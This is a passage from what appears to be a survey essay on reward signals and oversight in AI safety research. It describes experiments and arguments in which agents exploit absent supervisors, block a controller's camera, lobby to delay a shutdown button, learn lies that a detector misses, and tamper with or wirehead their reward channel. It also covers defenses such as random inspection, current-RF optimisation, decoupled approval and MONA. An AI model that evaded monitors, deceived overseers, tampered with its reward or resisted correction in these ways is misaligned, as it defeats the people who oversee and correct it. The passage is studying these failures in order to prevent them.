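Choosing a number in between doesn't solve the problem. If silence counts as a reading of 2, an agent that always works well gets a 2 whether or not the operator is there, so it has no preference. An idle agent gets an 8 when watched and a 2 when alone, so it prefers to be alone, and once alone it has no reason to start working. No constant can be the right reading for every unwatched hour, because the right reading depends on what the agent did in that hour.

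*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a well-known experiment on how an agent behaves when a missing signal counts as no penalty. The agent moved around a small grid with two routes to a goal. Reaching the goal earned 50 points, and each step lost 1 point. The short route crossed a yellow tile, which carried a 30-point penalty only if a supervisor was present. The supervisor was present in half the episodes, chosen at random, and the agent could see whether the supervisor was there. A separate score, hidden from the agent, deducted 30 points for crossing the tile in every episode, because the researchers wanted the agent to take the long route either way.

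Two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, trained for a million steps on each of 20 random seeds, and the worst quarter of the runs was dropped. Both algorithms learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent. They earned high rewards but did poorly on the hidden score.

Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither algorithm had any way to learn that the tile was still off limits in unsupervised episodes. Taking the short route was the best policy for the rewards the agents received, and the experiment confirms that ordinary learning finds that policy without needing a concept of a supervisor. The agents could not control whether the supervisor was there, so avoidance is the only way of influencing the supervisor that the task tests. Leike and colleagues compare it to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

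Later research proposed treating a missing signal as a reward the agent hasn't observed. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) separates the reward from the agent's observation of it. The environment always generates a reward, and a second process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it. When the monitor is off, the agent receives a symbol meaning "no observation" instead of a number. The agent's objective is to maximise the sum of all rewards, including those it never sees. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

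For an agent that aims to do good work, a dial reading is evidence about the quality of that work, so the agent gains nothing by suppressing it. This distinguishes it from a signal minimiser, whose whole objective is to lower the reading.

Parisi and colleagues describe a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The owner can penalise it on returning, but the floor may have dried by then, or the robot may have learned to spill water only where nobody looks. The robot has to learn that spilling is bad whether or not anyone is home, which is hard when it can't see the rewards. In another of their examples, an agent moves between three places and can ask for monitoring without losing reward. Its best policy has a true total reward of 0. If the agent treats missing rewards as zeros, not asking seems to avoid penalties, so it adopts a worse policy whose total reward appears to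 be 2.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) studies the problem in a larger task, in which a robot waters eight plants on a 10-by-10 grid. Watering a dry plant earns 1 point, overwatering loses 1, and wetting the floor loses 0.2. The robot can ask to see its rewards, at a penalty of 0.2 per step. A version that treated unseen rewards as zero learned to ask for monitoring continuously. This is the reverse of the earlier failure, because going unmonitored hides positive rewards in this task, whereas it hid penalties in the earlier one. A version that learned to predict the rewards soon stopped asking and watered the plants almost optimally.

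The predictions also carried over to places where nobody ever watched. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling monitored only the left half of the room, the robot looked after the plants in both halves. But when they put cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one lost the robot a point, it watered them about as often as the plants. It had never seen a penalty for doing so. A more cautious version trained many reward predictors and chose actions that did well under the most pessimistic of them. It cut watering of the unfamiliar species that the original robot had watered most to about a fifth of the original rate, though that rate had varied widely between runs, and it didn't neglect familiar plants. An agent that predicts what an absent operator would say therefore has no reason to avoid the operator, but it can still be wrong about matters on which the operator never gave an opinion.

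### Blocking the camera and lobbying the public

In the absent-supervisor task, the agent could only take advantage of an existing gap in supervision. Stuart Armstrong's essay *A toy model of the control problem* (2015) describes a robot that creates one. It pushes blocks around a grid with a hole in one corner, and its designers want exactly one block in the hole. A simple controller monitors the hole through a camera that looks along the bottom row, and switches the robot off as soon as the camera shows a block in the hole.

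The robot gets a reward of 1 at the end for having a block in the hole, minus a tiny penalty for each step. But each block in the hole has only a 0.99 chance of triggering the reward. A second block raises the chance to 0.9999, and all six raise it to 0.999999999999. The robot's best plan is to push one block in front of the camera, push others into the hole behind it, and deliver the blocking block last. The controller switches the robot off only after that last delivery.

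The incentive here is tiny. The second block is worth about 0.01 and the sixth about one ten-billionth, so the full plan is worthwhile only if the step penalty is even smaller. A perfect planner will still pursue a gain that small if nothing outweighs it. Armstrong adds that the robot needs no model of the controller, because an agent that learns by trial and error could stumble on the same behaviour. The agent also needs little freedom. In another version, a program only chooses which block an obedient robot pushes next, and it can still arrange for a block to end up in front of the camera.

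Readers objected that a penalty for extra blocks would have fixed the problem, and that somebody would notice the robot's odd behaviour during training. Both objections are fair for a grid this small. One reply was that people can easily dismiss a model simple enough for everyone to see the mistake, but that the mistake would be harder to spot in a realistic task.

Armstrong later programmed a simplified version, described in *Toy model of the AI control problem*, and varied how many steps ahead the robot planned. At depth 3, it crashed itself to stop losing points, like the robot that walked into the pit. At depth 6, it pushed in one box and the controller switched it off, as the designers intended. At depth 17, it blocked the camera first and pushed in two boxes, and at depth 20 it pushed in all of them. Testing the robot at depth 6 would not have revealed the incentive to deceive, which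 was already there, because the robot couldn't yet plan far enough ahead to act on it.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulates persuasion with an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. The public is gradually turning against petrol cars and, without lobbying, will press a button at the end of step 6. After the press, the agent loses 2 points for each petrol car it builds. In any step, it can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

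To lobby for one step, the agent gives up one petrol car, worth 2. Each extra step before the press is worth 10, the difference between ten petrol cars and ten electric ones. Holtman computed the agent's best plan at different levels of lobbying power, the number of steps by which one round of lobbying moves the press. With no power, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric. At every level above zero that Holtman tried, it lobbied for delay, and at the highest levels the public never pressed the button. The agent always obeyed the button once somebody had pressed it, so an observer who checked only for obedience would have missed the lobbying.

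Holtman then varied the reward for electric cars built after the press, with lobbying power fixed at 0.6. The agent lobbied to delay the press when the reward was below 2 points per car, and to bring it forward when the reward was above 2. At exactly 2 points, it earned the same before and after the press and didn't lobby. The simulated agent predicts its world perfectly and has nothing to learn, so the result shows what the incentives favour. An actual system might miss the opportunity to lobby or fail to exploit it.

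Office operators would face the same problem if they announced a stricter standard under which good work averaged 3 instead of 2, because each hour the agent delayed the change would lower its total by one point. They could remove the incentive by subtracting 1 from every reading after the change, but they would have to know the right correction beforehand. Holtman points out that if people choose the balancing value only when they press the button, the agent can lobby them about the value instead. In Holtman's design, which develops an idea of Armstrong's, the agent calculates the value itself when they press the button.

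### Learning not to get caught

The simulated agents follow the incentives in their rewards because their algorithms make them good at collecting rewards. It is less clear what a more general system would want after people had long rewarded its good conduct and punished its bad conduct. Steven Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that it would learn not to get caught.

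Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Game scores qualify, as do rewards from a model trained on examples of good and bad answers. The dissatisfaction dial also qualifies, since the operator sees letters but not motives. Such a reward penalises lies only when they are discovered, so it enforces "don't get caught lying" rather than "don't lie".

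Byrnes argues that because overseers can't catch every violation, particularly the borderline ones, training will sometimes reward a violation that nobody noticed. "Follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" then predicts the rewards more accurately than "follow the rules", and over time it becomes the agent's motivation. Byrnes expects such an agent to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm undetected. He makes this claim mainly about future systems that learn and plan roughly as human brains do, and extends it to language models only if most of their competence comes to depend on reinforcement learning.

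Byrnes doubts that punishing an agent often for sneaky behaviour would make it dislike such behaviour in general, even if overseers set traps, known as honeypots, that look like safe opportunities to break the rules. He argues that an agent caught in a trap learns that this particular opportunity was a bad one. Similarly, someone who buys a stale scone still likes good scones. He also imagines a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished for several escape attempts. If a riot later left the gate open and the guards dead, we would expect the prisoner to escape.

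The prisoner in the example already wanted to leave before anyone punished him, whereas an agent trained from the start might never acquire such a wish, which makes the example less persuasive. Byrnes's argument that the agent would acquire one relies on violations that escaped punishment, so it depends on how many there are and whether the agent can learn what they have in common.

A second objection is that learning systems favour simple lessons, and "follow the rules" is the simpler one. Byrnes answers that these systems already learn exceptions when exceptions bring better results, as when a game-playing program learns to avoid Pac-Man's ghosts except when they turn blue. In his view, simplicity would lead the agent to follow the rules only if it had no evidence that it could benefit from sneaky violations.

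A commenter on the essay raised what seems a stronger objection, that monitors only need to be good enough that the agent can't exploit them systematically. Byrnes accepted that AI assistants might stop an equally capable agent from drifting very far towards scheming. But he maintained that the agent would still come to want to escape control if it were sure of getting away with it, even if it never got the chance.

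Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found support for both sides. They trained language models using labels that scored a truthful answer at 1, an undetected lie at 2 and a detected lie at −1. With these scores, a model that lied without regard to the detector would outscore a truthful one only if the detector caught fewer than a third of its lies. Yet when the training method let models try out their own answers, over 85% of the answers were deceptive once the detector's catch rate fell below roughly 70 to 75%. The models had learned to tell lies that the detector missed, as Byrnes predicts.

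But the models stayed mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies, or when training kept them close to a model that was already honest. So an imperfect monitor can be good enough, as the commenter argued. These results concern behaviour, but Byrnes's claim is about what an agent would do if it knew it was safe. A model that rarely lies under a good detector might still lie if it knew the detector was off.

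### Random inspection

Leike and colleagues suggest keeping the agent uncertain about whether anybody is watching. They borrow the idea from the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates would always feel watched. If a supervisor inspects at random, the agent always has a reason to behave as though the supervisor were there.

In the absent-supervisor task, an agent that can't tell whether the supervisor is present faces an expected penalty of $30q$ points for crossing the yellow tile, where $q$ is the probability of supervision. At the original 50%, the expected penalty is 15 points, so the long route is better unless it adds more than 15 steps. If it adds four steps, supervision in about one episode in seven is enough to make it the better route.

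The office operator could likewise look in at random for one hour in ten on average, and leave the dial at 0 the rest of the time. An honest day then has an expected total of 2 and an idle day 8, so working is still better. The agent also has less to gain from disabling the operator. If a failed attempt still brings ten hours at 10, the chance of success needed to make an attempt worthwhile rises from 0.8 to 0.98. However, the advantage of work over idleness shrinks from 60 points to 6, so a small extra penalty for effort, such as a point for every hour of work, would make idleness the better choice. The agent also gets a tenth as much feedback to learn from.

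Random inspection works only if the agent can't recognise an inspection. An agent that can would act like the one in the 2017 experiment, which behaved well in supervised episodes and took the short route in the others. Byrnes expects very powerful systems to distinguish real opportunities from traps. He still recommends honeypots to check whether training has worked, but not as the main way to shape a system's goals.

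The inspector also has to recognise misconduct. An inspector who checks a fifth of the work and notices half the faults in it detects only 10% of all faults. If the agent knows which faults the inspector overlooks, it can commit those without being caught, however often the inspector checks. Leike and colleagues also mention penalising the agent for any difference between its supervised and unsupervised behaviour. That would discourage it from cheating only when unsupervised, but would not penalise an agent that deceived the inspector in the same way at all times.

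Finally, the penalty has to outweigh the gain, and somebody has to be left to impose it. Inspections can deter an agent from trying to remove its operators only through the chance that the attempt fails, because if it succeeds, nobody remains to raise the signal.

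## Changing the signal itself: reward tampering and wireheading

An agent that can change the number after the operator has set it doesn't need to flatter, mislead or lock out anyone. In the office, a wire carries the dial's position to a computer, where a program converts it into the number the agent receives. If the agent edits that program to output 0 every hour, the day's total is 0, whatever the operator thinks of the work.

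*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of interference reward tampering and divides it into tampering with the reward function and tampering with the function's inputs. The reward function is the rule that turns information about the world into a number. An agent tampers with the function when it rewrites the rule, overwrites the rule's output or corrupts the feedback that people use to train the rule. It tampers with the inputs when it leaves the rule alone but supplies false information. For example, some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves. A capable enough agent could tamper with the function by using this bug to set its own score. A self-driving car would be tampering with the inputs if it used a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to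 have arrived.

An agent can also score well because somebody wrote a bad rule. Everitt and colleagues count this as gaming, not tampering, because the rule and its inputs work as built. In their account, an agent tampers when it violates something the designers took for granted, for instance that it would not edit the code or avoid the person who sends corrections. Observers therefore cannot identify tampering from behaviour alone. They must also know which part of the world counts as the reward function and which influences on it the designers allow.

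### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem that helps show what an agent has reason to influence. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else that matters. A solid arrow from X to Y means X can affect Y. A dotted arrow into a square marks information the agent has when it decides.

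The diagram for one hour in the office has six nodes. The square is the agent's action, and the diamond is minus the reading, because the agent tries to keep the reading low. The four circles are the correspondence, what the operator sees of it, the operator's standards, and the conversion program. An arrow runs from the correspondence to what the operator sees, and arrows run to the diamond from what the operator sees, the standards and the program, because these three determine the reading. The action has an arrow to each circle, since the agent can answer letters, hide letters, talk to the operator and edit the program. The diagram for a full day is ten copies of this one, with arrows from each hour's standards and program to the next hour's, so one early edit can lower every later reading.

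Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. In the diagram, the agent can have such a goal for a circle only if the circle lies on a path of arrows from a square to a diamond. The designers had in mind the path through the correspondence, but the program also lies on a path. If the operators moved the program to a machine the agent couldn't reach, the arrow from the action to the program would disappear, and the agent would no longer have any reason to edit the program.

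The test can rule out an incentive when the path is missing, but it can't prove that an incentive exists when the path is there. For example, if every reading were already 0, the agent would gain nothing by editing the program, even though the arrows would still be there. A second rule is that if a circle affects the diamond only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. A train timetable that the agent reads before booking travel is one such circle.

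The table below classifies the ways of lowering the dial under this scheme. The operator, the dial and the program together count as the reward function, and what the operator sees is the input to that function.

| Way of lowering the reading | What the agent changes | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Answering letters | The correspondence | The intended route |
| Doing showy work that the operator overrates | The correspondence | Gaming |
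| Idling while the operator is out and silence counts as 0 | Nothing in the channel | Gaming |
| Hiding unanswered letters | What the operator sees | Input tampering |
| Flattering or threatening the operator | How the operator rates the same work | Function tampering |
| Removing the operator so that the default value applies | Who or what sets the reading | Function tampering |
| Turning the dial, editing the program or overwriting the stored number | The rule or its output | Function tampering |

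Someone who counted only the conversion program as the reward function would classify several of these differently. They would treat the dial's position as an input, so flattery, threats and turning the dial by hand would all be input tampering.

### What counts as wireheading

After the agent edits the program, the readings stay at 0 for the rest of the day, which is the best possible result under the agent's objective. The edit is a failure only because the designers wanted someone to answer the letters.

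*Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Armstrong, 2019) makes this point with an AI whose reward depends on whether a person presses a button. If the person is a tester who should press it when the AI behaves well, an AI that tricks the tester into pressing it is wireheading. But if the person is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers want the button pressed so that the inspector will go away, the same software is doing what its developers want when it plays the same trick.

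Armstrong's follow-up essay, *Defining AI wireheading*, considers an AI rewarded for raising air pressure. Armstrong counts it as wireheading if the AI rewrites its reward counter, alters the wire into the counter, threatens the people who decide what goes down the wire, takes over the world's barometers, or builds a small pressurised dome around each one. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would also be an unwanted way to raise the pressure, but Armstrong doesn't call it wireheading, because the AI has changed the atmosphere and not just the instruments. On this definition, an agent wireheads when it neglects the intended goal and manipulates some narrow channel for measuring it, so that the channel no longer measures the goal properly. "Narrow" has no sharp boundary, so if the domes grew until they merged into one around the planet, the case would gradually stop being wireheading.

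Everitt replied that he had moved away from the word "wireheading". He prefers to separate gaming from tampering, and then to say what the agent tampered with: its reward function, its observations or the preferences of the person giving feedback. This vocabulary is more useful to an engineer, since securing the reward program does not stop an agent from influencing its operator through flattery. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) keeps the older word but separates the remedies in a similar way. It proposes better reward design to address the exploitation of bad rules, and systems that cannot control their own reward signal to address wireheading. But "tampering" depends on the designers' intentions as much as "wireheading" does, because Everitt and colleagues define it by the conditions the designers assumed.

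Whether altering the channel fulfils the agent's goal also depends on which part of the channel the goal refers to. An agent that minimises the number in its memory succeeds by overwriting the memory. An agent that minimises the dial's position gains nothing from overwriting the memory, because the pointer still stands at 8, but the agent could turn the dial. An agent that minimises the operator's actual dissatisfaction gains nothing from overwriting the memory or turning the dial, but it might sedate the operator. In general, an agent gains nothing by tampering downstream of the quantity it minimises, but everything upstream is a possible target.

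### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) gave the problem a standard form in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their agents are idealised planners modelled on AIXI. Each agent's observations first pass through a "delusion box", which runs whatever program the agent chooses. The box initially leaves the observations unchanged, but the agent can make it output the maximum reward at every step.

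Three of the four agents they consider use the box. A reinforcement-learning agent seeks reward, and reward is part of what it observes, so it sets the reward to the maximum of 1. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, which generously assumes perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

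$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If a dial reading of 0 gives a reward of 1 and a reading of 10 gives a reward of 0, good work earns 0.8 an hour and the threshold is about 83%. An agent that can only idle earns 0.2 an hour, so its threshold is about 56%.

A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is a pattern in its observations, uses the box when faking the pattern takes fewer steps than bringing it about. A prediction-seeking agent uses the box to produce observations so regular that it always predicts them correctly. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can, does not consistently use the box, because it learns little from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them.

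### Utility defined over a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that the trouble comes from defining utility over observations. Hibbard's agent infers a model of the world from its observations and actions, and then computes utility from the model.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent directly observes a variable that is either true or false and can change, at random, only once every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the variable's next value. It can be certain of three predictions in four and has an even chance of getting the other right, so its average score is 0.875. The agent can also overwrite its own observations, but it would then have to guess every time, and its average would fall to 0.5. It leaves its observations alone because the score depends on the variable itself, not on what the agent observes. In another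 example, the agent must track a variable it never observes directly, and it protects its observations for the same reason.

Hibbard shows this only for the two examples, not for a general class of agents. The agent needs its observations because the world is partly unpredictable. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need them, so it would neither gain nor lose anything by deluding itself. The designers also have to specify the relevant part of the model before the agent has learned it. If the specification matches nothing in the finished model, the agent may fail.

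An office agent on this plan would minimise the number of unanswered letters. It would still use the dial readings, but only as evidence about the letters, so it would no longer be a signal minimiser. The plan works only if the chosen fact is something other than the signal. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a utility function over states of the world can refer to the agent's sensor. An agent with such a function may model the office very well and still prefer the state in which it has rigged the dial.

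*Environmental goals*, an article on Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment, describes the remaining difficulty as giving the agent a goal about a cause of its sense data. The designers want an apricot on a plate, but the agent receives only camera images and a signal from an observer's button. While the agent is weak, it can get the signal only by providing real apricots. A stronger agent might make cheap fakes, take over the button or put a screen in front of the camera. The article also considers training an agent, over many examples, not to interfere with its reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, comments there that this training might not help if somebody else interfered with the button, whereas an agent that had identified the apricot as its goal would probably keep providing apricots.

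Everitt and colleagues study the same idea under the name of belief-based rewards. Their example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and each diamond there is supposed to earn 1 point per step and each rock to lose 1. In one version, the agent sees only four nearby tiles and can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A standard agent covers all four tiles with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. If the reward is instead computed from the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, the pictures earn nothing, because the agent knows they are pictures. The agent still has an incentive to game how the reward function interprets those beliefs. It might look for a state of mind that the function wrongly counts as delivered diamonds.

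### Does the sign matter?

Reversing the sign of the signal does not change the incentive to use the delusion box. If the average cost is $\bar c = 1 - \bar r$, the threshold becomes $1/(1+\bar c)$, which is still 83% for good work. Causal influence diagrams show which variables affect which and contain no signs, so results that depend on a missing path also hold for costs.

The signal's value after the agent is replaced matters more. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can overwrite the agent's program. They argue that, in a special case, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. In that case, the agent can have a perfect reward for as long as it keeps its program, and its only possible replacement is a simpleton that sets the reward to 0. Zero is the worst reward on their scale but the best reading on the office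 dial, so a signal minimiser that had fixed its reading at 0 would be as indifferent to such a replacement as to its own death. If the replacement's reading were 10, the agent would try to survive, as in the original argument.

A floor on the signal also limits how much an agent can gain by tampering. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether this makes such signals safe, using agents close to signal minimisers. Each agent had three needs, for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors, and its drive was the sum of their squares. It earned reward whenever the drive fell, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model of animal motivation. The drive started at 0.75, so relieving it could never earn more than 0.75 in an episode. The agent could earn a separate reward of up to 1 for finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal.

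Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is input tampering, because it changes the levels that the reward function uses. The agents learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 runs without the action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. On a second task, the count fell from 20 of 20 to none.

This outcome did not earn the most reward. In the best plans, the agent pressed the reset once or twice and then solved the task, for a total of at least 1.46, while the agents that failed collected about 0.7. The failing agents behaved almost randomly, and in some settings they pressed the reset less often than chance, so it would be an exaggeration to say that they learned to tamper. They probably failed partly because an agent with no needs left gets no relief from picking up a key or opening a door, and so loses the intermediate rewards that lead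 to the goal. That can't be the whole explanation, because in one setting agents with no needs at all solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with the reset solved it in only 1 of 20.

A small penalty for pressing the reset fixed the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, and with 0.1 all of them did. The tampering action in this experiment was a single labelled button, but a penalty works only if somebody has already identified the action and can detect its use.

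### Judging plans by the present reward function

Another design leaves the reward function open to change but removes the benefit of changing it. The agent predicts the future states that a plan would bring about, and scores them with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves, and call it current-RF optimization, with RF short for reward function. At time $k$, the agent maximises

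$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k),$$

where $S_t$ is the predicted state at time $t$ and $\Theta_k$ stands for the settings of the present reward function. A standard agent would use $\Theta_t$, the settings in force when each reward arrives. Suppose the office agent considers editing the program at the start of the day and then idling. A standard agent predicts a total of 0. An agent with the new design asks what the unedited program and the operator's present standards would make of ten idle hours, and gets 80.

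Hibbard (2013) gives a human parallel in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He chooses not to become a methamphetamine addict because he predicts that, as an addict, he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he judges that future by his current values.

Everitt and colleagues work through the consequences in a second version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid. The reward function starts out wrong, rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. Passing a tile that represents the user corrects it. Two other tiles flip the sign of the reward, one for rocks and one for diamonds. With one rock and one diamond, the rewards per step are as follows:

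| In the goal area | Starting function | Corrected function | Both signs positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock only | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Diamond only | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A standard agent makes both signs positive and delivers both objects, because 2 is the highest number in the table. An agent that judges plans by the starting function scores the same plan 0 and prefers to deliver the rock, which scores 1.

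How this agent treats the user depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If it recognises that a corrected version of itself would deliver the diamond, it scores the correction at −1 by the starting function, so it avoids the user, keeps the mistaken function and collects rocks. If it plans as though it would go on collecting rocks after a correction, the correction makes no difference to its score, so it has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the other tiles. Once the user has corrected it, it collects diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce agents of this more correctable kind. But such an agent also won't protect a good reward function from accidents.

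The results depend on assumptions that can fail, such as the assumption that the reward function affects only the agent's choices. An agent that could win other people's trust by displaying a cooperative reward function would have a reason to install one. The design also does not prevent input tampering, because a photograph of answered letters scores as well under the present function as under any other. A human operator is harder to consult about imaginary futures than a program, so the office agent would need a learned model of the operator's standards, and it might find plans that the model rated too highly. The agent would not be a signal minimiser in the original sense, because it would give no weight today to a low reading that an edited program would produce tomorrow.

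### Learning a reward the agent cannot influence

An agent can also treat the correct reward function as an unknown fact and everything its operators tell it as evidence. The agent cannot change that function, and it maximises expected reward under its beliefs about what the function is. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. In the diagram, the operators' feedback now affects the diamond only through the agent's later decisions, so the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. On the grid, an agent that trusts the user goes to the user first and then delivers diamonds.

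The incentive to get information can itself cause harm. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. The agent also needs to understand correctly how feedback relates to the truth, because it will ignore a correction if it wrongly decides that the correction carries no information.

Learning from evidence does not by itself stop an agent from rigging that evidence. Everitt and Hutter show this with a chess-playing agent that can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It gives a probability of 2/3 to the true utility function, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to a mistaken one, under which losing is worth 1. Losing has an expected value of −1/3, so the agent should avoid it. But it could lose and also fix its reward sensor at 1. A reward of 1 for a lost game is consistent only with the mistaken function, so the agent would then be certain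 that losing was good. An agent that scores the plan by these later beliefs gives it a value of 1.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow the agent only those actions for which two predictions of its reward agree. One prediction comes from the agent's model of the physical world, including the sensor, and the other from its current beliefs about utility. With a rigged sensor, the physical model predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, while the agent's beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of 1/3, so the action is forbidden. Everitt and Hutter prove that the restricted agent chooses as though it were maximising utility under its current beliefs. In a small simulation, a standard agent always chose a state with a rigged sensor, while the restricted agent learned what it should about utility and, under most settings, had only honest states to choose from. The proof covers a single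 action followed by a single reward, and the designers must know that the sensor is honest in some situations.

In a further variant, the agent maximises the reward function that the operators would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. On the grid, that policy is to walk to the user and stay there, after which the function would reward diamonds. The agent therefore delivers diamonds without having to visit the user. However, it may ignore a genuine correction that the operators would not have made if it had followed the harmless policy.

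None of these agents is a signal minimiser, since they use readings only as evidence.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, changed the training procedure instead of the agent's planning. In ordinary training, an agent acts and receives feedback on that action, by which time the action may have corrupted the feedback. Their agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one, $a$, and asks the supervisor about the other, the query $k$. The supervisor's feedback $\tilde d$, which $a$ may have corrupted, then updates only the probability of $k$. In the version for policy gradients, a common family of learning algorithms, the update to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is

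$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing $k$ in state $s$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If tampering adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the query, that amount is independent of $k$. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ over the policy's own choices is always zero, so the corruption cancels out on average.

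In the office, suppose an honest operator would rate answering letters at 2 and rigging the dial at 8, and that rigging takes 10 off the next reading. In ordinary training, answering scores 2 and rigging scores 8 − 10 = −2, so the agent learns to rig the dial. With decoupling, if the agent rigs the dial with probability $p$, both ratings fall by $10p$ on average, so answering stays 6 points better.

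A real dial can't go below 0, so a rigged one is more likely to read 0 whatever the query. That violates the assumption, but answering still rates better on average, at $2(1-p)$ against $8(1-p)$ for rigging, unless the agent rigs the dial every time, in which case the readings carry no information. An action that improves only its own rating is more dangerous. Suppose rigging the dial also convinces the operator that rigging is fine, and leaves the rating for answering at 2. Rigging then averages $8(1-p)$, which falls below 2 once $p$ exceeds 0.75. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing, and suspect that their method may still work if the agent seldom chooses them.

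They tested the method in a simulated 3D world in which the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, and the agent can push the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored value ever differed from the true value by more than a set amount. An agent trained on true rewards, which didn't need the blocks, still tampered in 6% of episodes.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
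|---|---|---|
| True rewards, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (two algorithms) | 26% and 18% | 9.5 and 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (the same two algorithms) | 12% and 6% | 11.9 and 13.7 |

The agent trained against a detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting the detector off. Approval without decoupling produced most of the reduction in tampering. Approval agents seek only immediate approval, so they tampered when they happened to pass a block but didn't go looking for one. Adding decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

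The results are averages over two runs, and the approval came from a network that had already learned the task, not from a person. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), who built the simulator, add in *REALab* that the blocks are less closely tied to the task than people are in real settings, which makes tampering less likely in the simulator. The trained agent is a signal minimiser only in a weak sense. Readings still shape it, but where the method works, they favour the actions an honest supervisor would rate best rather than those that produce the lowest readings.

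### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build on the finding that short-sighted agents make no special effort to tamper. Their agent maximises only the reward for its current step. To make it useful on longer tasks, an overseer adds a second reward for how much the step seems likely to help later. The overseer judges this before seeing the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent may have an incentive to control all of them.

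One of their experiments is a two-block version of Armstrong's grid, in which a robot can block a camera and then push extra blocks into a hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, while the short-sighted agent with good approval pushed in one block and stopped. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. Training one step at a time gave lower measured scores but better programs, even though both methods used the same rewards.

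The method doesn't prevent tampering that takes a single step, and the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the step it is taking. The approval must also not depend on real outcomes. In a task about loan decisions, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the results of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job. The agent was supposed to leave out applicants' nationality, but it soon learned to hint at it through the tone of its summaries, and the copy used the hints. A short-sighted agent also won't learn good long-term strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems and intend it for much more capable ones.

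An office agent trained this way would minimise the signal only one reading at a time, while also taking into account the operator's opinion of its latest step. It would have no reason to spend the morning picking the lock on the computer room to lower the afternoon's readings, unless the operator approved. But it would still have a reason to edit the program if the door were open and the edit took effect within the hour.

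## Deadlines and the incentives they create

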